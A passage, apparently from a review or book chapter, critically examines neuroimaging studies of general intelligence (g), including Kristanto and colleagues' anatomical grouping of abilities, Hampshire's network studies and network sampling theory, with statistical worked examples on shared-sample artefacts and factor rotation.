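Kievit concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Turtles all the way down* (2014), that supervenience agrees best with both the theoretical arguments and the data. This conclusion depends on the two models being fair translations of the two theories. The psychologist Barrett, in *Bridging Token Identity Theory and Supervenience Theory Through Psychological Construction* (2011), welcomed the attempt to make such assumptions explicit but thought the reflective model was the wrong translation of identity theory.

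Barrett reasons that if a mental state is nothing more than a brain state, a good enough scan would measure the state itself, and that state would cause the person's test answers. The model would not need a further hidden variable behind both. With several brain measures, she would add them up to estimate the brain state and model that state as the cause of the test scores. But this is very close to the formative model. If she is right, an identity theorist can accept the 2012 result by saying that *g* is identical to a weighted combination of brain properties.

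The two theories are closer still if identity applies only to individual instances of a mental state. In this version, called token identity theory, each instance is identical to some brain state, but instances of the same kind need not have anything physical in common. In Barrett's example of fear, freezing, startling more easily and avoiding a threat depend on distinct circuits, none of which is the brain's fear circuit. Barrett sees no real conflict between token identity and supervenience, so a model that fits one can hardly rule out the other.

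Barrett also doubts that a weighted sum captures supervenience. In a sum, a region contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the brain is like. Many supporters of supervenience think that mental properties emerge from how the parts are organised, just as the properties of bread depend on more than its ingredients. She argues that the standard statistical models could not represent this, even if researchers added interactions between variables. The objection seems right, though a sum may still be a useful approximation for differences between fairly similar brains.

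The 2012 study tests two measurement models and has limited bearing on the philosophical theories. The distinction between the models is still useful, because someone who claims to have found the neural basis of *g* should be able to say whether the brain measure reflects *g* or helps to determine it.

### The circularity argument

Both models assume that the test scores measure intelligence. Akbay argues that researchers have never established this independently, because they have defined intelligence by their tests and judged the tests by that definition. Alfred Binet, who developed the first intelligence test in France in 1905, revised it partly to make it agree with teachers' assessments. The American psychologist Lewis Terman adapted Binet's test and later judged his 1937 revision by its agreement with his earlier version. David Wechsler, who created the family of tests that Kievit and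 colleagues used, objected to relying on schools, asking how school progress could show that a test worked if the point of the test was to improve on teachers' judgements. According to Akbay, Wechsler then relied on the same criteria.

Some circularity is normal when a science begins. Early thermometers were poor, and nobody had a good theory of temperature to correct them with. But better instruments led to better theory, which led to better instruments, and temperature is now defined without reference to mercury thermometers. Akbay thinks intelligence research never got this far, and calls its history "degenerate bootstrapping". Factor analysis doesn't remove the circularity, since the factors come from correlations between the same tests. When Alan Kaufman based a test on theories of how the brain processes information, critics complained that it did not measure the broad abilities in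 the CHC model.

Brain measurements do not supply the missing independent check if researchers choose them because they correlate with IQ. Akbay's main brain-based example is the Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory, which Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed in 2007. It attributes differences in *g* to 14 areas, mostly in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain, and to the connections between them. Researchers pick out such areas because they correlate with IQ, so citing them as evidence that IQ measures something real would again be circular. The study by Kievit and colleagues is open to the same complaint, since IQ determined which eight brain measures went into the models.

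The argument is strong against using brain correlates to validate IQ, but it can be taken too far. Kievit and colleagues started from IQ and still found that the simplest account of a "neuro-*g*" did not fit, so starting from psychometrics doesn't guarantee a psychometric conclusion. IQ also predicts the risk of death, which isn't defined by a test. That evidence avoids the circularity, though it supports only the summary claim.

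Akbay accepts that brain research can avoid this problem when it asks questions that don't depend on IQ. Haier found that people with higher scores showed less brain activity while solving reasoning problems, and comparisons of expert Tetris players with beginners showed a similar pattern. Akbay tentatively suggests that a high score may partly reflect having already learned ways to solve such problems. If so, learning produces some of the physical differences that correlate with *g*, and the formative model is incomplete because its arrows run only from brain to ability. To find out, researchers would have to track how brains change as people learn, and be willing to revise the list of abilities if it did not match the brain data, including groupings derived from anatomy.

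## Deriving abilities from cortical anatomy: the study of Kristanto and colleagues

Psychologists built the CHC model from test scores alone. One way to check it is to group the tests by the brain areas related to them, ignoring how well the scores correlate, and see whether the same abilities appear. Kristanto and colleagues tried this in a study published in 2022. They call the resulting grouping of abilities a neurometric structure.

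Kristanto and colleagues used data on 838 adults aged 22 to 35 from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans and test results. They used scores from 15 tasks: three for fluid reasoning, two for comprehension knowledge, two for memory, four for executive function and four for speed.

### From scans to overlaps

The researchers used an atlas that divides the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, into 360 areas. In every person, they measured each area's thickness, how much myelin (the fatty coating that speeds up nerve signals) it contains, how sharply it bends and how deep its folds are. They correlated each of the four properties with performance on each task across people. They counted an area as related to a task if at least one property correlated with the task at a *p*-value below .05. With 838 people, a correlation of about .07, positive or negative, is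 enough to meet that threshold.

This produced a map of related areas for each task. To compare two maps, the researchers calculated an overlap index by dividing the number of areas that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. The index ranges from 0, when the maps share no areas, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose 60 areas are related to a vocabulary test, 40 to a reasoning test and 25 to both. Together the maps cover 60 + 40 − 25 = 75 areas, so the index is 25/75, or .33.

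The index counts an area as shared by two tasks even if its thickness is related to one task and its folding to the other. It also counts an area as shared even if thicker cortex there goes with better scores on one task and worse scores on the other.

Kristanto and colleagues chose a threshold of .05 because they wanted areas that several tasks share. In earlier work, Kristanto and others had found that stricter thresholds picked out areas specific to a single task.

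Fifteen tasks make 105 pairs, so the researchers put the 105 overlaps in a table and ran a factor analysis on it, as if the overlaps were correlations. To see how stable the result was, they split the participants into random halves 30 times and repeated the whole analysis in each of the 60 half-samples.

### Three groups instead of five

A model with the expected five abilities fitted the test scores. The abilities correlated with one another. The weakest correlation was .26, between executive function and comprehension knowledge. The strongest was .79, both between fluid reasoning and comprehension knowledge and between executive function and speed.

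The anatomical overlaps gave three factors in the full sample and in 47 of the 60 half-samples. Fluid reasoning and comprehension knowledge merged into one factor, while executive function and speed each had their own. The two memory tasks loaded weakly and moved between factors from one half-sample to the next. The five-ability model fitted the overlaps poorly, mainly because reasoning, comprehension and memory were too similar to tell apart.

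Kristanto and colleagues describe this as partial agreement and find it remarkable that executive function and speed emerged from such different kinds of data. They suggest that memory may depend on widely distributed areas, or on structures beneath the cortex that their atlas captured poorly.

Some of the difference between five abilities and three may come from using different methods. The researchers analyzed the scores with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a structure chosen in advance fits the data. They analyzed the overlaps with exploratory factor analysis, where the number of factors is chosen based on the data. An exploratory analysis of the same scores might also have produced fewer than five. A fairer comparison would use the same method on both tables.

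### Separate areas with dense connections

The researchers next looked for the core areas of each group, defined as those related to every task in that group. They found 26 for the merged reasoning and comprehension group, 32 for executive function and two for speed. The overlap index was .07 between the first group and executive function, .03 between executive function and speed, and 0 between the first group and speed. By comparison, the maps for two conditions of the same executive task overlapped by about .5. They concluded that the abilities have well-separated areas.

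Small sets rarely overlap much, however. Two random sets of 26 and 32 areas out of 360 would share about 2.3 on average (26 × 32/360), for an overlap index of .04. An index of .07 means that the real sets share four. The areas for the two larger groups are therefore no more separate than random ones would be. One of the two speed areas is also an executive area.

Scans that trace nerve fibres showed that the core areas were more densely connected than the brain as a whole. This held on average whether the researchers kept the strongest 10%, 20% or 50% of all connections between areas, although the two speed areas were connected only at 50%. Areas related to some but not all of a group's tasks were more sparsely connected than average. The dense links between groups surprised Kristanto and colleagues, because brain networks usually have fewer connections between them than within them. They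 see these links as the neural counterpart of *g*. In their view, the abilities are distinct because their areas are separate, but correlate because those areas are connected.

However, *g* describes differences between people, whereas the researchers averaged the connections across people. An averaged map cannot show whether people with denser connections do better, or whether their abilities are more strongly correlated. The connections could be equally dense in everyone, and then they would explain none of the correlations between scores. Kristanto and colleagues suggest that future studies look at how differences in these connections relate to general intelligence, which would be a much better test. Comparing the core areas with other sets of areas that lie equally close together would also help, because neighbouring areas tend to have more connections with each other.

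### Chance correlations shared between tasks

Reading the three groups as independent evidence about abilities has a more basic problem. Every map uses the same people, so correlations between their task scores can make the maps overlap even if no brain area is related to any task. The calculation that follows is based on the study's method and is not a published criticism.

Even if the thickness of a cortical area is unrelated to performance on two tasks, A and B, its correlation with A will differ slightly from zero in any finite sample. For example, the people with thicker cortex there may happen to include a few who are good at A. If scores on A and B correlate positively, those people will tend to be good at B too, so the area will probably correlate with B by chance in the same direction.

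We can work out how strong this effect is. With *n* people and all measures standardized, the correlation between thickness *x* and task A is approximately

$$r_{Ax}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}A_k x_k$$

where *A*ₖ and *x*ₖ are the score and thickness of person *k*. The formula for task B is the same with *B*ₖ in place of *A*ₖ. Across many unrelated brain measures, each of these correlations has a variance of 1/*n*. When we multiply the two sums, the terms that combine different people average to zero, which leaves

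$$\text{cov}(r_{Ax},r_{Bx})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}A_kB_k=\frac{r_{AB}}{n}$$

Dividing by the variance, 1/*n*, cancels the sample size and shows that the chance correlations of A and B with the brain correlate with each other at *r*_AB, just as the scores do.

With a 5% threshold on a single property, each task will have about 18 of the 360 areas in its map by chance alone. If the scores on two tasks are uncorrelated, their maps will share about one of the 35 areas that appear in at least one map, for an overlap of .03. If the scores correlate .7, the maps will share about six of 30 areas, for an overlap of .20.

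Kristanto and colleagues counted an area if any of its four properties passed, which makes the maps larger. If the properties are unrelated to one another, each task will have about 67 areas by chance. The expected overlaps are:

| Correlation between scores | Overlap using one property | Overlap using any of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .03 | .10 |
| .15 | .03 | .11 |
| .30 | .05 | .13 |
| .70 | .20 | .26 |
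| .90 | .42 | .47 |

The four properties are probably somewhat related, so the true chance values for this study may lie between the two columns. In either column, tasks with more strongly correlated scores have more similar maps. A factor analysis of such overlaps would therefore tend to recover groups already present in the scores, and this would look like confirmation from brain data.

The table also suggests another reason why memory might have failed to form a group. Overlap rises slowly at low correlations, so two tests with a correlation of .30 overlap only .02 or .03 more than two unrelated tests. If an ability's tests correlate only modestly, they could easily fail to form a group, whatever the ability's basis in the brain.

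Geneticists have the same problem when they correlate many genetic variants with two traits. *A correction for sample overlap in genome-wide association studies* shows by simulation that using some of the same people in both studies makes the results correlate even when no variant affects either trait. *Novel loci for childhood body mass index and shared heritability* gives a formula in which the spurious part is

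$$r_{AB}\times\frac{n_{\text{shared}}}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}}$$

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the sizes of the two studies. When both use exactly the same people, the fraction is 1 and the spurious correlation equals the correlation between the traits, as in the brain calculation above. Geneticists can separate this part from real shared influences because real influences should be stronger for variants that are inherited together with many others, whereas the effect of shared people is the same for every variant. Kristanto and colleagues had no equivalent correction.

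Chance can probably explain some of their other results as well. Together, the 15 maps covered about 80% of the cortex, but each area was tested 60 times (15 tasks times four properties). If the tests were independent and no property was related to any task, about 95% of the areas would still pass the threshold at least once.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of the overlap, though. If five tests correlate about .5 with one another, chance alone should put only a few of the 360 areas in all five maps, but the researchers found 26 that were related to all five reasoning and comprehension tasks. The rest of the overlap could reflect anatomy that matters for thinking, but it could also reflect anything else that affects many areas and many scores at once, such as sex, age or overall brain size. The researchers used simple correlations, which don't adjust for these.

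### The reply to the charge of redundancy

Kristanto and colleagues raise a version of this worry. They ask whether the overlaps and the score correlations might have a similar structure simply because both involve task performance. They reply that scores can correlate even when tasks depend on different brain networks, and give two pairs of tasks as examples. Scores on a working memory test in which people sort lists and a test of memory for picture sequences correlated .3, but the tests' maps overlapped by only .1. Scores on an attention test with distracting arrows and a reading test correlated only .15, but their maps overlapped by .3.

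The first pair doesn't support their claim. For a score correlation of .3, we would expect an overlap between .05 and .13 by chance alone, so an overlap of .1 is about what we would see if neither task were related to any area.

The second pair is better evidence. Its overlap of .3 is well above the chance value of about .11, so the maps must contain something besides chance correlations shared between the scores. But the overlap need not reflect a common set of areas for a common ability, since the index also depends on the size of the maps. Two maps that each contained 46% of the areas, placed independently, would overlap by .3. Many weak relationships between anatomy and each task could produce this result, even if the tasks shared no more areas than expected by chance for maps of that size.

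The reply therefore shows only that the two tables differ, not that they are independent. The scores could have shaped most of the grouping and still left a few mismatched pairs.

The resampling does not solve the problem, because all 15 maps within each half-sample still come from the same people, about 419 of them. Scores that correlate in one half will also correlate in the other, so chance will produce similar overlaps in both. Finding three factors in 47 of 60 half-samples shows that the result is fairly stable, but an artefact of the procedure would be stable too. The 60 results are also far from independent, since each uses half of the same 838 people. The researchers put siblings in different halves, which makes the two halves of each split more alike than two groups of unrelated people would be.

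In the published version, Kristanto and colleagues also predicted each score from all four properties of an area together, instead of testing the properties one at a time. They got equivalent results in eight of ten half-samples. This makes it less likely that the grouping depends on the any-of-four rule, but the maps again come from the same participants.

A small change to the design would make the evidence more convincing. The researchers could take the map for task A from one half of the sample and the map for task B from the other, keeping members of each family in the same half. Chance correlations in the two halves would then be unrelated, so correlated scores could no longer create overlaps by themselves. If the three groups still appeared, the anatomy would explain them. The same design would also show how well the map for a single task replicates in new people, which limits how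 much any comparison between tasks can mean.

Another option is to shuffle the brain scans across people, so that each person's full set of scores is paired with someone else's scan. Repeating the analysis on many shuffled datasets would show which groups appear when brain and performance are unrelated.

### Accuracy and speed

The groups also match how the researchers scored the tasks. They scored reasoning, comprehension and memory by the number or proportion of correct answers, and executive function and speed by how fast people gave correct answers. So the merged group contains only accuracy scores, and the other two contain only speed scores. Kristanto and colleagues draw a similar contrast between difficult tasks scored for accuracy and easy ones scored for speed.

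They take the separation of the first group from speed as support for research suggesting that accuracy and speed depend on different brain networks. But the separation could also arise because people differ in how they trade speed against care, and in how quickly they press a button once they have decided. These differences would affect all the timed scores, whatever ability each task is supposed to measure. One of the two core areas for speed is in the motor cortex, which controls movement, so at least part of the speed group may concern pressing buttons.

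The scoring can't explain why the timed tasks split into two groups. Executive function and speed scores correlated as strongly as reasoning and comprehension scores did, but only reasoning and comprehension merged in the anatomy. This counts in favour of the anatomical analysis, but the executive group has a weakness. Its four scores come from only two tests, with two scores from each. One test asks people to sort cards by colour or shape, and the other asks them to respond to an arrow among arrows that point the same way or the opposite way.

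Two conditions of one test usually give very similar scores. If the scores correlated at .9, chance alone would produce an overlap of about .47. The researchers found about that much overlap between the two card-sorting conditions, and .54 between the two arrow conditions. Their model of the scores allowed for extra similarity between conditions of the same test, but their exploratory analysis of the overlaps did not.

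This also affects how to read the second most common result, in which executive function split into two groups, one with the card-sorting scores and the other with the arrow scores. Kristanto and colleagues interpret the groups as switching between tasks and holding back a response, two processes that psychologists often combine. But the study had only one test for each process, so the split could just as well be between the two tests.

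The speed group is somewhat more varied. It contains three different tests, one of which people took inside the scanner. Scoring every task for both accuracy and speed would help show whether the groups reflect abilities. If they do, the accuracy and speed scores from a reasoning test should fall in the same group.

### How reliable are links between single areas and test scores?

All of this assumes that a map of areas related to a task is reasonably accurate. Larger studies give reasons to doubt it.

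Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In their main analysis of 3,928 children, they correlated cortical thickness and functional connectivity with 41 measures of cognition, mental health and background. Functional connectivity is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. Half of the correlations were smaller than .01 in size, and only the top 1% exceeded .06. The largest correlation that replicated in a separate group was .16.

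In a half-sample of 419 people, a correlation must reach nearly .10 to pass the 5% threshold. Most of the true correlations that Marek and colleagues describe are far smaller and would pass only if chance inflated them. The areas that pass will therefore be a mixture of unrelated areas, weakly related areas whose correlations were inflated by chance, and a few areas with stronger relationships. Marek and colleagues counted a result as replicated if it was significant and in the same direction in two samples of equal size. By that criterion, only about 5% of associations replicated with fewer than 500 people in each sample, and 25% replicated with 1,964 in each.

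The figures from Marek and colleagues combine many kinds of measures. Cognitive tests correlated more strongly with brain measures than questionnaires about mental health did, but cortical thickness, one of the four properties that Kristanto and colleagues used, gave weaker correlations than functional connectivity. Some of the strongest correlations also shrank when Marek and colleagues adjusted for family income, race and other background factors. Kharabian Masouleh, Eickhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations*, had reached a similar conclusion about grey matter volume. They found that studies of healthy adults are relatively unlikely to find a link between scores on standard psychological tests and brain structure.

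Poor reliability makes the shared-sample problem worse. When relationships are weak and the threshold is lenient, chance findings can make up much of each map. They would hardly matter if the maps consisted mostly of strong, real relationships.

Brain scans still contain information about ability. Methods that combine many weak relationships predict scores much better than any single area does. In Marek and colleagues' data, the best combined prediction from functional connectivity correlated .39 with crystallized intelligence (another name for comprehension knowledge) in new people, compared with .16 for the best single connection. In *Relationship between cognitive abilities and mental health*, 45 sets of brain measures from more than 11,000 children together predicted *g* in children from other research sites with a correlation of .54, or about 29% of the variation between children. Spisak,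 Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue that such combined methods don't always need thousands of people.

However, good prediction doesn't show that the anatomical groups are reliable. A combined model can predict well without identifying precisely which areas matter, and Marek and colleagues found that the weights on individual brain measures remained variable even with about 2,000 people. The overlap index depends entirely on which areas are in each map.

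Much larger samples would give better maps. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* relates *g* to the thickness, folding and other properties of the cortex using three cohorts, the largest with 40,383 people. In a sample that large, chance typically moves a correlation by about .005, compared with .05 in a half-sample of 419. Mapping each task in separate people would still be worthwhile, because 5% of unrelated measures pass a 5% threshold however many people take part.

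### Comparison with activation maps

In their study of 12 tasks, Eich and colleagues avoided the shared-sample problem almost completely. They made each task's brain map by comparing average activity during the task with activity during rest, without using test scores to decide which parts of the brain to include. A correlation between scores on two tasks therefore doesn't automatically make their maps look alike. For this reason, the match they found between scores and brain maps is better evidence than the partial agreement in the anatomical study, even though their sample was much smaller.

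A different weakness of their design is that tasks meant to measure the same ability also had similar formats. All three reasoning tasks allowed up to 85 seconds for each problem, with a 35-second pause before the next. The synonym and antonym tasks differed only in the instruction, and two of the three speed tasks differed only in whether people compared letters or patterns. Brain activity depends on how often people read something, decide and press a button, so similar maps could partly reflect similar routines.

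The researchers also always tested memory and reasoning in one scanning session and vocabulary and speed in the other. When they allowed only three factors, the same pairs merged, memory and reasoning in the scores and vocabulary and speed in the brain maps. They also analysed the two sessions differently, modelling whole blocks of activity for vocabulary and speed but individual correct answers for memory and reasoning. Mixing the abilities within each session and varying the format within each ability would show how much these differences matter.

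Even with four factors, the brain maps and the scores agree less closely than they first appear to. Picture naming is meant to measure vocabulary, and in the scores it loads .798 on the vocabulary factor. In the brain maps, it loads only .368 on vocabulary and .661 on speed, though Eich and colleagues still count it as a vocabulary task. When they allowed a fifth factor, picture naming separated from the other tasks in the brain maps but stayed with vocabulary in the scores. They point out that it was the only task in which people answered aloud instead of pressing a button.

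## Brain activation during tests: Hampshire's study and the dispute over it

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), Adam Hampshire, Roger Highfield, Beth Parkin and Adrian Owen compared groupings of test scores with groupings of activation maps, much as Eich and colleagues later did. Hampshire's team drew a much bolder conclusion, arguing that *g* appears mainly because each test uses several brain networks at once.

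Hampshire's team scanned only 16 people doing 12 tasks, but 44,780 members of the public did the same tasks online. The tasks included repeating digits, mentally rotating shapes and planning a series of moves. None of them tested vocabulary or general knowledge, so the study left out one of the main broad abilities in the CHC model.

The online scores gave three factors: short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability. The researchers grouped the tasks by brain activity in much the same way, but used voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, in place of people. Two tasks belonged together if the same voxels responded strongly to both. They focused on the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that are active in many kinds of demanding tasks. Within it they found two networks, one more active in memory tasks and the other in reasoning tasks. A verbal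 network appeared when they included the rest of the brain.

Hampshire and Owen (2014), in *RE: Comment about 'Fractionating Human Intelligence'*, give the loadings from the scores and from the whole brain. Here are five of the tasks, with the score loading before each slash and the brain loading after it:

| Task | Memory | Reasoning | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visuospatial working memory | .69 / .78 | .21 / .48 | .07 / .28 |
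| Spatial rotation | .14 / .49 | .66 / .84 | .08 / .16 |
| Digit span | .26 / .45 | −.20 / .09 | .71 / .83 |
| Verbal reasoning | .05 / .09 | .33 / .78 | .66 / .55 |
| Paired associates | .58 / .58 | −.04 / .61 | .25 / .41 |

Across all 12 tasks, the score and brain loadings correlate above .8 for each of the three factors, but some tasks load differently in the two analyses. Verbal reasoning loads mostly on the verbal factor in the scores but mostly on the reasoning factor in the brain data. Learning paired associates does not load on the reasoning factor in the scores but loads .61 on it in the brain data.

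All the brain loadings are positive, so every task activates every network to some extent. Hampshire and colleagues used this to explain *g*. If each network has its own capacity, and people's capacities in different networks are unrelated, scores on any two tests will still correlate because both tests draw on the same networks.

Hampshire's study was small, with sixteen participants. The University of Illinois describes a later analysis in which task-based fMRI experiments were only modestly replicable even with about 30 participants. However, Hampshire's study needed only the average response to each task, which is easier to estimate than differences between people, and Hampshire and Owen found that the loadings varied little between participants.

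### Rotation and the general factor

Richard Haier, one of the two psychologists behind the Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory, and his colleagues objected to how Hampshire's group chose its factors. Factor analysis can show how many dimensions a set of scores needs, but it doesn't determine the direction of the axes, just as we can turn the grid on a map without moving the towns. Researchers choose the direction in a step called rotation. Hampshire's group chose a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes each test load mainly on one of them. A general factor above these factors would produce correlations between them, so this choice rules one out in advance.

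An invented example shows how much freedom there is. Suppose that any two memory tests correlate .68, any two reasoning tests correlate .68, and a memory test correlates .32 with a reasoning test. All of these descriptions give exactly those correlations:

| Description | Memory tests load | Reasoning tests load | Correlation between the two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks: every test uses two independent networks | .80 and .20 | .20 and .80 | 0 |
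| Unrotated: a general factor and a contrast between the two kinds of test | .71 and .42 | .71 and −.42 | 0 |
| Higher-order *g*: each test uses one network | .82 and 0 | 0 and .82 | .47 |

For example, all three versions give a correlation of about .32 between a memory test and a reasoning test. The calculation is .80 × .20 + .20 × .80 with mixed tasks, .71 × .71 − .42 × .42 in the unrotated version, and .82 × .82 × .47 with a higher-order *g*. So Haier and colleagues were right that the scores cannot justify the rotation.

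Hampshire and Owen replied that brain scans can separate abilities that are mixed together in a person's test scores. They argued that networks occupy different places in the brain, so researchers can measure activity in each place directly, without rotating factors. They correlated the average activity of six regions in the frontal and parietal lobes and the insula across the 12 tasks. The regions fell into two sets, with correlations of .59 to .98 within sets and −.24 to .10 between them. None of the between-set correlations was statistically significant.

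This is good evidence that the multiple-demand network isn't a single unit, although 12 tasks are too few to show that the two sets are independent, since an observed correlation of .06 would be compatible with a true one of about .6. More importantly, these are correlations across tasks, while *g* concerns correlations across people. Two networks can respond to different tasks and still both work well in the same people, perhaps because those people slept well or have healthier blood vessels. Haier and colleagues had also made this point, writing that there is "no logical reason to conclude that g is not unitary" just because several networks are involved, and Hampshire and Owen agree.

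Haier's group also suggested that the unrotated brain factor might be a "neuro-*g*", a general factor in the brain itself. Hampshire and Owen checked whether the tasks that load most on this brain factor also load most on the unrotated factor in the scores. The correlation was .17 within the multiple-demand network and .38 in the whole brain, neither significant. They conclude that the unrotated brain factor is a poor candidate for neuro-*g*. But this comparison is a weak test of a general factor, because such a factor may affect all the tasks about equally. In the invented example, every test loads .71 on the general factor, so there would be no differences between tests to correlate.

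The rotation still has some support from the brain after this exchange, since the rotated factors match the networks and the unrotated one doesn't. But this match doesn't show whether people with a good memory network also tend to have a good reasoning network. *Overemphasized “g”* cites the 2012 study alongside Kievit and colleagues as evidence that intelligence is not unitary, a conclusion that is fair for networks but too strong for differences between people.

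### Mixed tasks or correlated networks

Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014), in *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability*, responded to the 2012 study by comparing a higher-order *g* with models in which each test blends several abilities. According to Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues, in *Brief response to Ashton and colleagues regarding Fractionating Human Intelligence*, Ashton's group came to accept that scans give a fairly clear measure of how far tasks share networks, but still objected that the 2012 analysis assumed the networks' capacities were uncorrelated. The group aptly compared the tasks to physical exercises. Rowing and climbing both use the arms and legs, so people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. But people with strong arms also tend to have strong legs, which can't be learned from a list of the muscles each exercise uses.

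Hampshire and Owen's answer was to vary the correlation between capacities and see which value fits. With two networks, a person's score on test *i* is

$$\text{score}_i=a_{i1}c_1+a_{i2}c_2+\text{error}_i$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the capacities of the person's networks, and *a*ᵢ₁ and *a*ᵢ₂ are how much the test depends on each. If the capacities correlate at ρ across people, the covariance between tests *i* and *j* is

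$$a_{i1}a_{j1}+a_{i2}a_{j2}+\rho\,(a_{i1}a_{j2}+a_{i2}a_{j1})$$

The scores alone can't determine both ρ and the *a*'s, so the descriptions in the table are interchangeable. But if the scans supply the *a*'s, only ρ is unknown. With weights of .80 and .20, a memory test and a reasoning test should have a covariance of .32 + .68ρ. If the observed value is .32, ρ must be 0.

The researchers did this by simulation. They generated capacities for imaginary people, with correlations of various sizes, and multiplied them by the activation levels from the scans. They then added noise to the simulated scores and ran a factor analysis that allowed the factors to correlate. The more strongly the capacities correlated, the more strongly the factors did. The factors in the real online scores correlated about as much as those in simulations where the capacities were unrelated. The number of factors was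 also evidence against strongly correlated capacities, since the simulated scores gave only one significant factor when the capacities correlated above .35, whereas the real scores gave three.

This is a proper answer to Ashton's group, because the simulations test the assumption that the capacities are uncorrelated. But it treats the activity in a network as a measure of how much performance depends on that network's capacity, and a network may be active in every task while limiting performance in only a few. In the invented example, if the weaker activity of .20 contributed nothing to performance, the higher-order description would apply again, with capacities that correlate .47.

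The baseline matters for the same reason. The researchers measured activity relative to rest, and almost any demanding task will raise activity above rest in many places. Hampshire and Owen acknowledge that, in their simulations, lowering the baseline or adding a general network has the same effect as making the capacities correlate. A higher baseline, such as an easy task with the same button presses, would therefore make the tasks look less mixed and leave more of the correlation for a real general factor to explain. Hampshire and Owen describe their result as an approximation. It shows that shared networks could account for most of *g* in this battery, but a higher-order *g* cannot be ruled out until someone measures how much each network matters for performance.

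Some evidence against a single factor also doesn't depend on scans. The groups of tasks related differently to people's background characteristics, and a single total score hides those differences. By VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's reasoning, these differences are a problem for the claim that one factor is all the tests share, but less of a problem for the CHC model.

### Network sampling theory

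Hampshire returned to the question with a larger group in *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* (Soreq, Violante and colleagues, 2021). The team scanned 60 young adults doing 12 tasks from the same battery. They were testing an updated form of Thomson's idea that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same elements.

In network sampling theory, the elements are the connections between brain regions that become active together during a task. Each task uses its own combination of connections from a common pool, and similar tasks use similar combinations. The same region can belong to many combinations, so the theory doesn't require a separate brain region for each ability.

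To test this, Soreq and colleagues compared all 66 pairs of tasks. For each pair, they measured how much the average activation maps overlapped, using the Dice coefficient (twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two maps' sizes). They measured psychometric similarity by treating each task's loadings on the three factors, taken from the earlier online scores, as coordinates and calculating the distance between the two tasks. The overlap and the psychometric similarity correlated at .63.

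Rotating the axes doesn't change the distance between two points, so Haier's complaint about rotation doesn't apply to this result. The researchers also made the maps without using the scanned people's scores, so the result avoids the shared-sample problem in the anatomical study by Kristanto and colleagues. When they looked only at regions active in all 12 tasks and compared how strongly each part responded, the correlation was still .54.

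It is less clear that the result confirms Thomson's theory in particular. If two tests use equal numbers of elements, and the elements vary independently and count equally, the correlation between the tests should equal the Dice coefficient for their elements. Every pair of maps overlapped by at least .7, and the average was .8. Yet the 2012 loadings imply a correlation of only about .53 even for the two most closely related tests, spatial span and visuospatial working memory. Active voxels therefore can't be Thomson's elements in any simple sense. This doesn't refute Soreq and colleagues, who identify the elements with connections, not voxels. But it means the overlap of the maps is only a rough proxy for the overlap the theory describes.

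The figure of .63 also comes from small differences between maps that are all very similar. Each task appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported significance (*p* < .001) is overstated.

Changes in connectivity distinguished the tasks more clearly than activity did. Soreq and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the 12 tasks a person was doing from one minute of scanning, and tested it on people it had not been trained on. Its accuracy score was 49% using activity, 69% using changes in connectivity and 74% using both, compared with about 8% by chance. It confused psychometrically similar tasks more often, as the theory predicts.

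But the tasks differ in more than the abilities they test. Classifiers trained to recognise broad types of task from connectivity scored 83% for psychometric type and 85% for the way people responded, such as making a single choice or clicking a sequence. Some of the resemblance between brain states may therefore come from similar movements. The timing of what appeared on the screen was not related to psychometric similarity, which rules out timing as a simple explanation.

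Network sampling theory's account of *g* differs from Thomson's. Soreq and colleagues suggest that *g* is a composite measure of how well a person's brain can leave its resting state and adopt the configuration that suits each task. They found that the classifier was more accurate for people who did better overall, with a correlation of .39 when it used connectivity across the whole cortex. With 58 people in this analysis, the true value could be anywhere from about .15 to .59. The correlation may also arise because people who do a task well are doing it as intended, while those who are lost or guessing produce a less typical pattern. In that case, the clear brain state would result from good performance rather than cause it.

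If the suggestion is right, the positive manifold would again have something close to a common cause. Each task uses different connections, but a single property, the capacity to reconfigure the brain, would differ between people and help with every task. Thomson's elements had no such property in common. Soreq and colleagues present their theory as reconciling the two traditions, and it does, but partly by including the kind of general capacity that Thomson had shown was not needed to explain the manifold.

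They also use the theory to explain why, as Spearman noticed, *g* accounts for more of the differences among low scorers than among high scorers. If high scorers have more specialised brain states, their tasks share fewer resources, so their scores on those tasks should correlate less. Testing this explanation would take far more than 60 people.

*The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) also links *g* to several networks, and reports that it relies on weak, long-range connections between them. But results in this area don't always replicate. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* found no replicable link between *g* and standard measures of how the brain's network is organised at rest, across four datasets with more than 2,000 people in total. Soreq and colleagues measured changes during tasks, which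 may be more informative, but their results need to be replicated on that scale.

### Predictions that the theories share

If memory and reasoning are entirely separate abilities, each with its own network, two memory tests will correlate more strongly with each other than with a reasoning test, and their activation maps will look more alike. The same two results follow if there are no such abilities, only thousands of small elements that tests use in different combinations, because memory tests will presumably share more elements with each other than with reasoning tests. Adding a general factor to either account changes neither prediction.

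A correlation of .63 between psychometric similarity and map overlap is therefore good evidence that the groups of tests don't just result from how psychologists analyse scores. It doesn't favour either separate abilities or sampling as the explanation. The same is true of the match that Hampshire's group found in 2012 and of the four groups in the study by Eich and colleagues.

More than half of the voxels that were active in any task were active in at least nine of the 12. This overlap may not favour sampling, because a region that is active in nine tasks could be necessary for only two of them. Damage to it would then impair those two and spare the other seven.

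## Brain damage, the multiple-demand network and the language network

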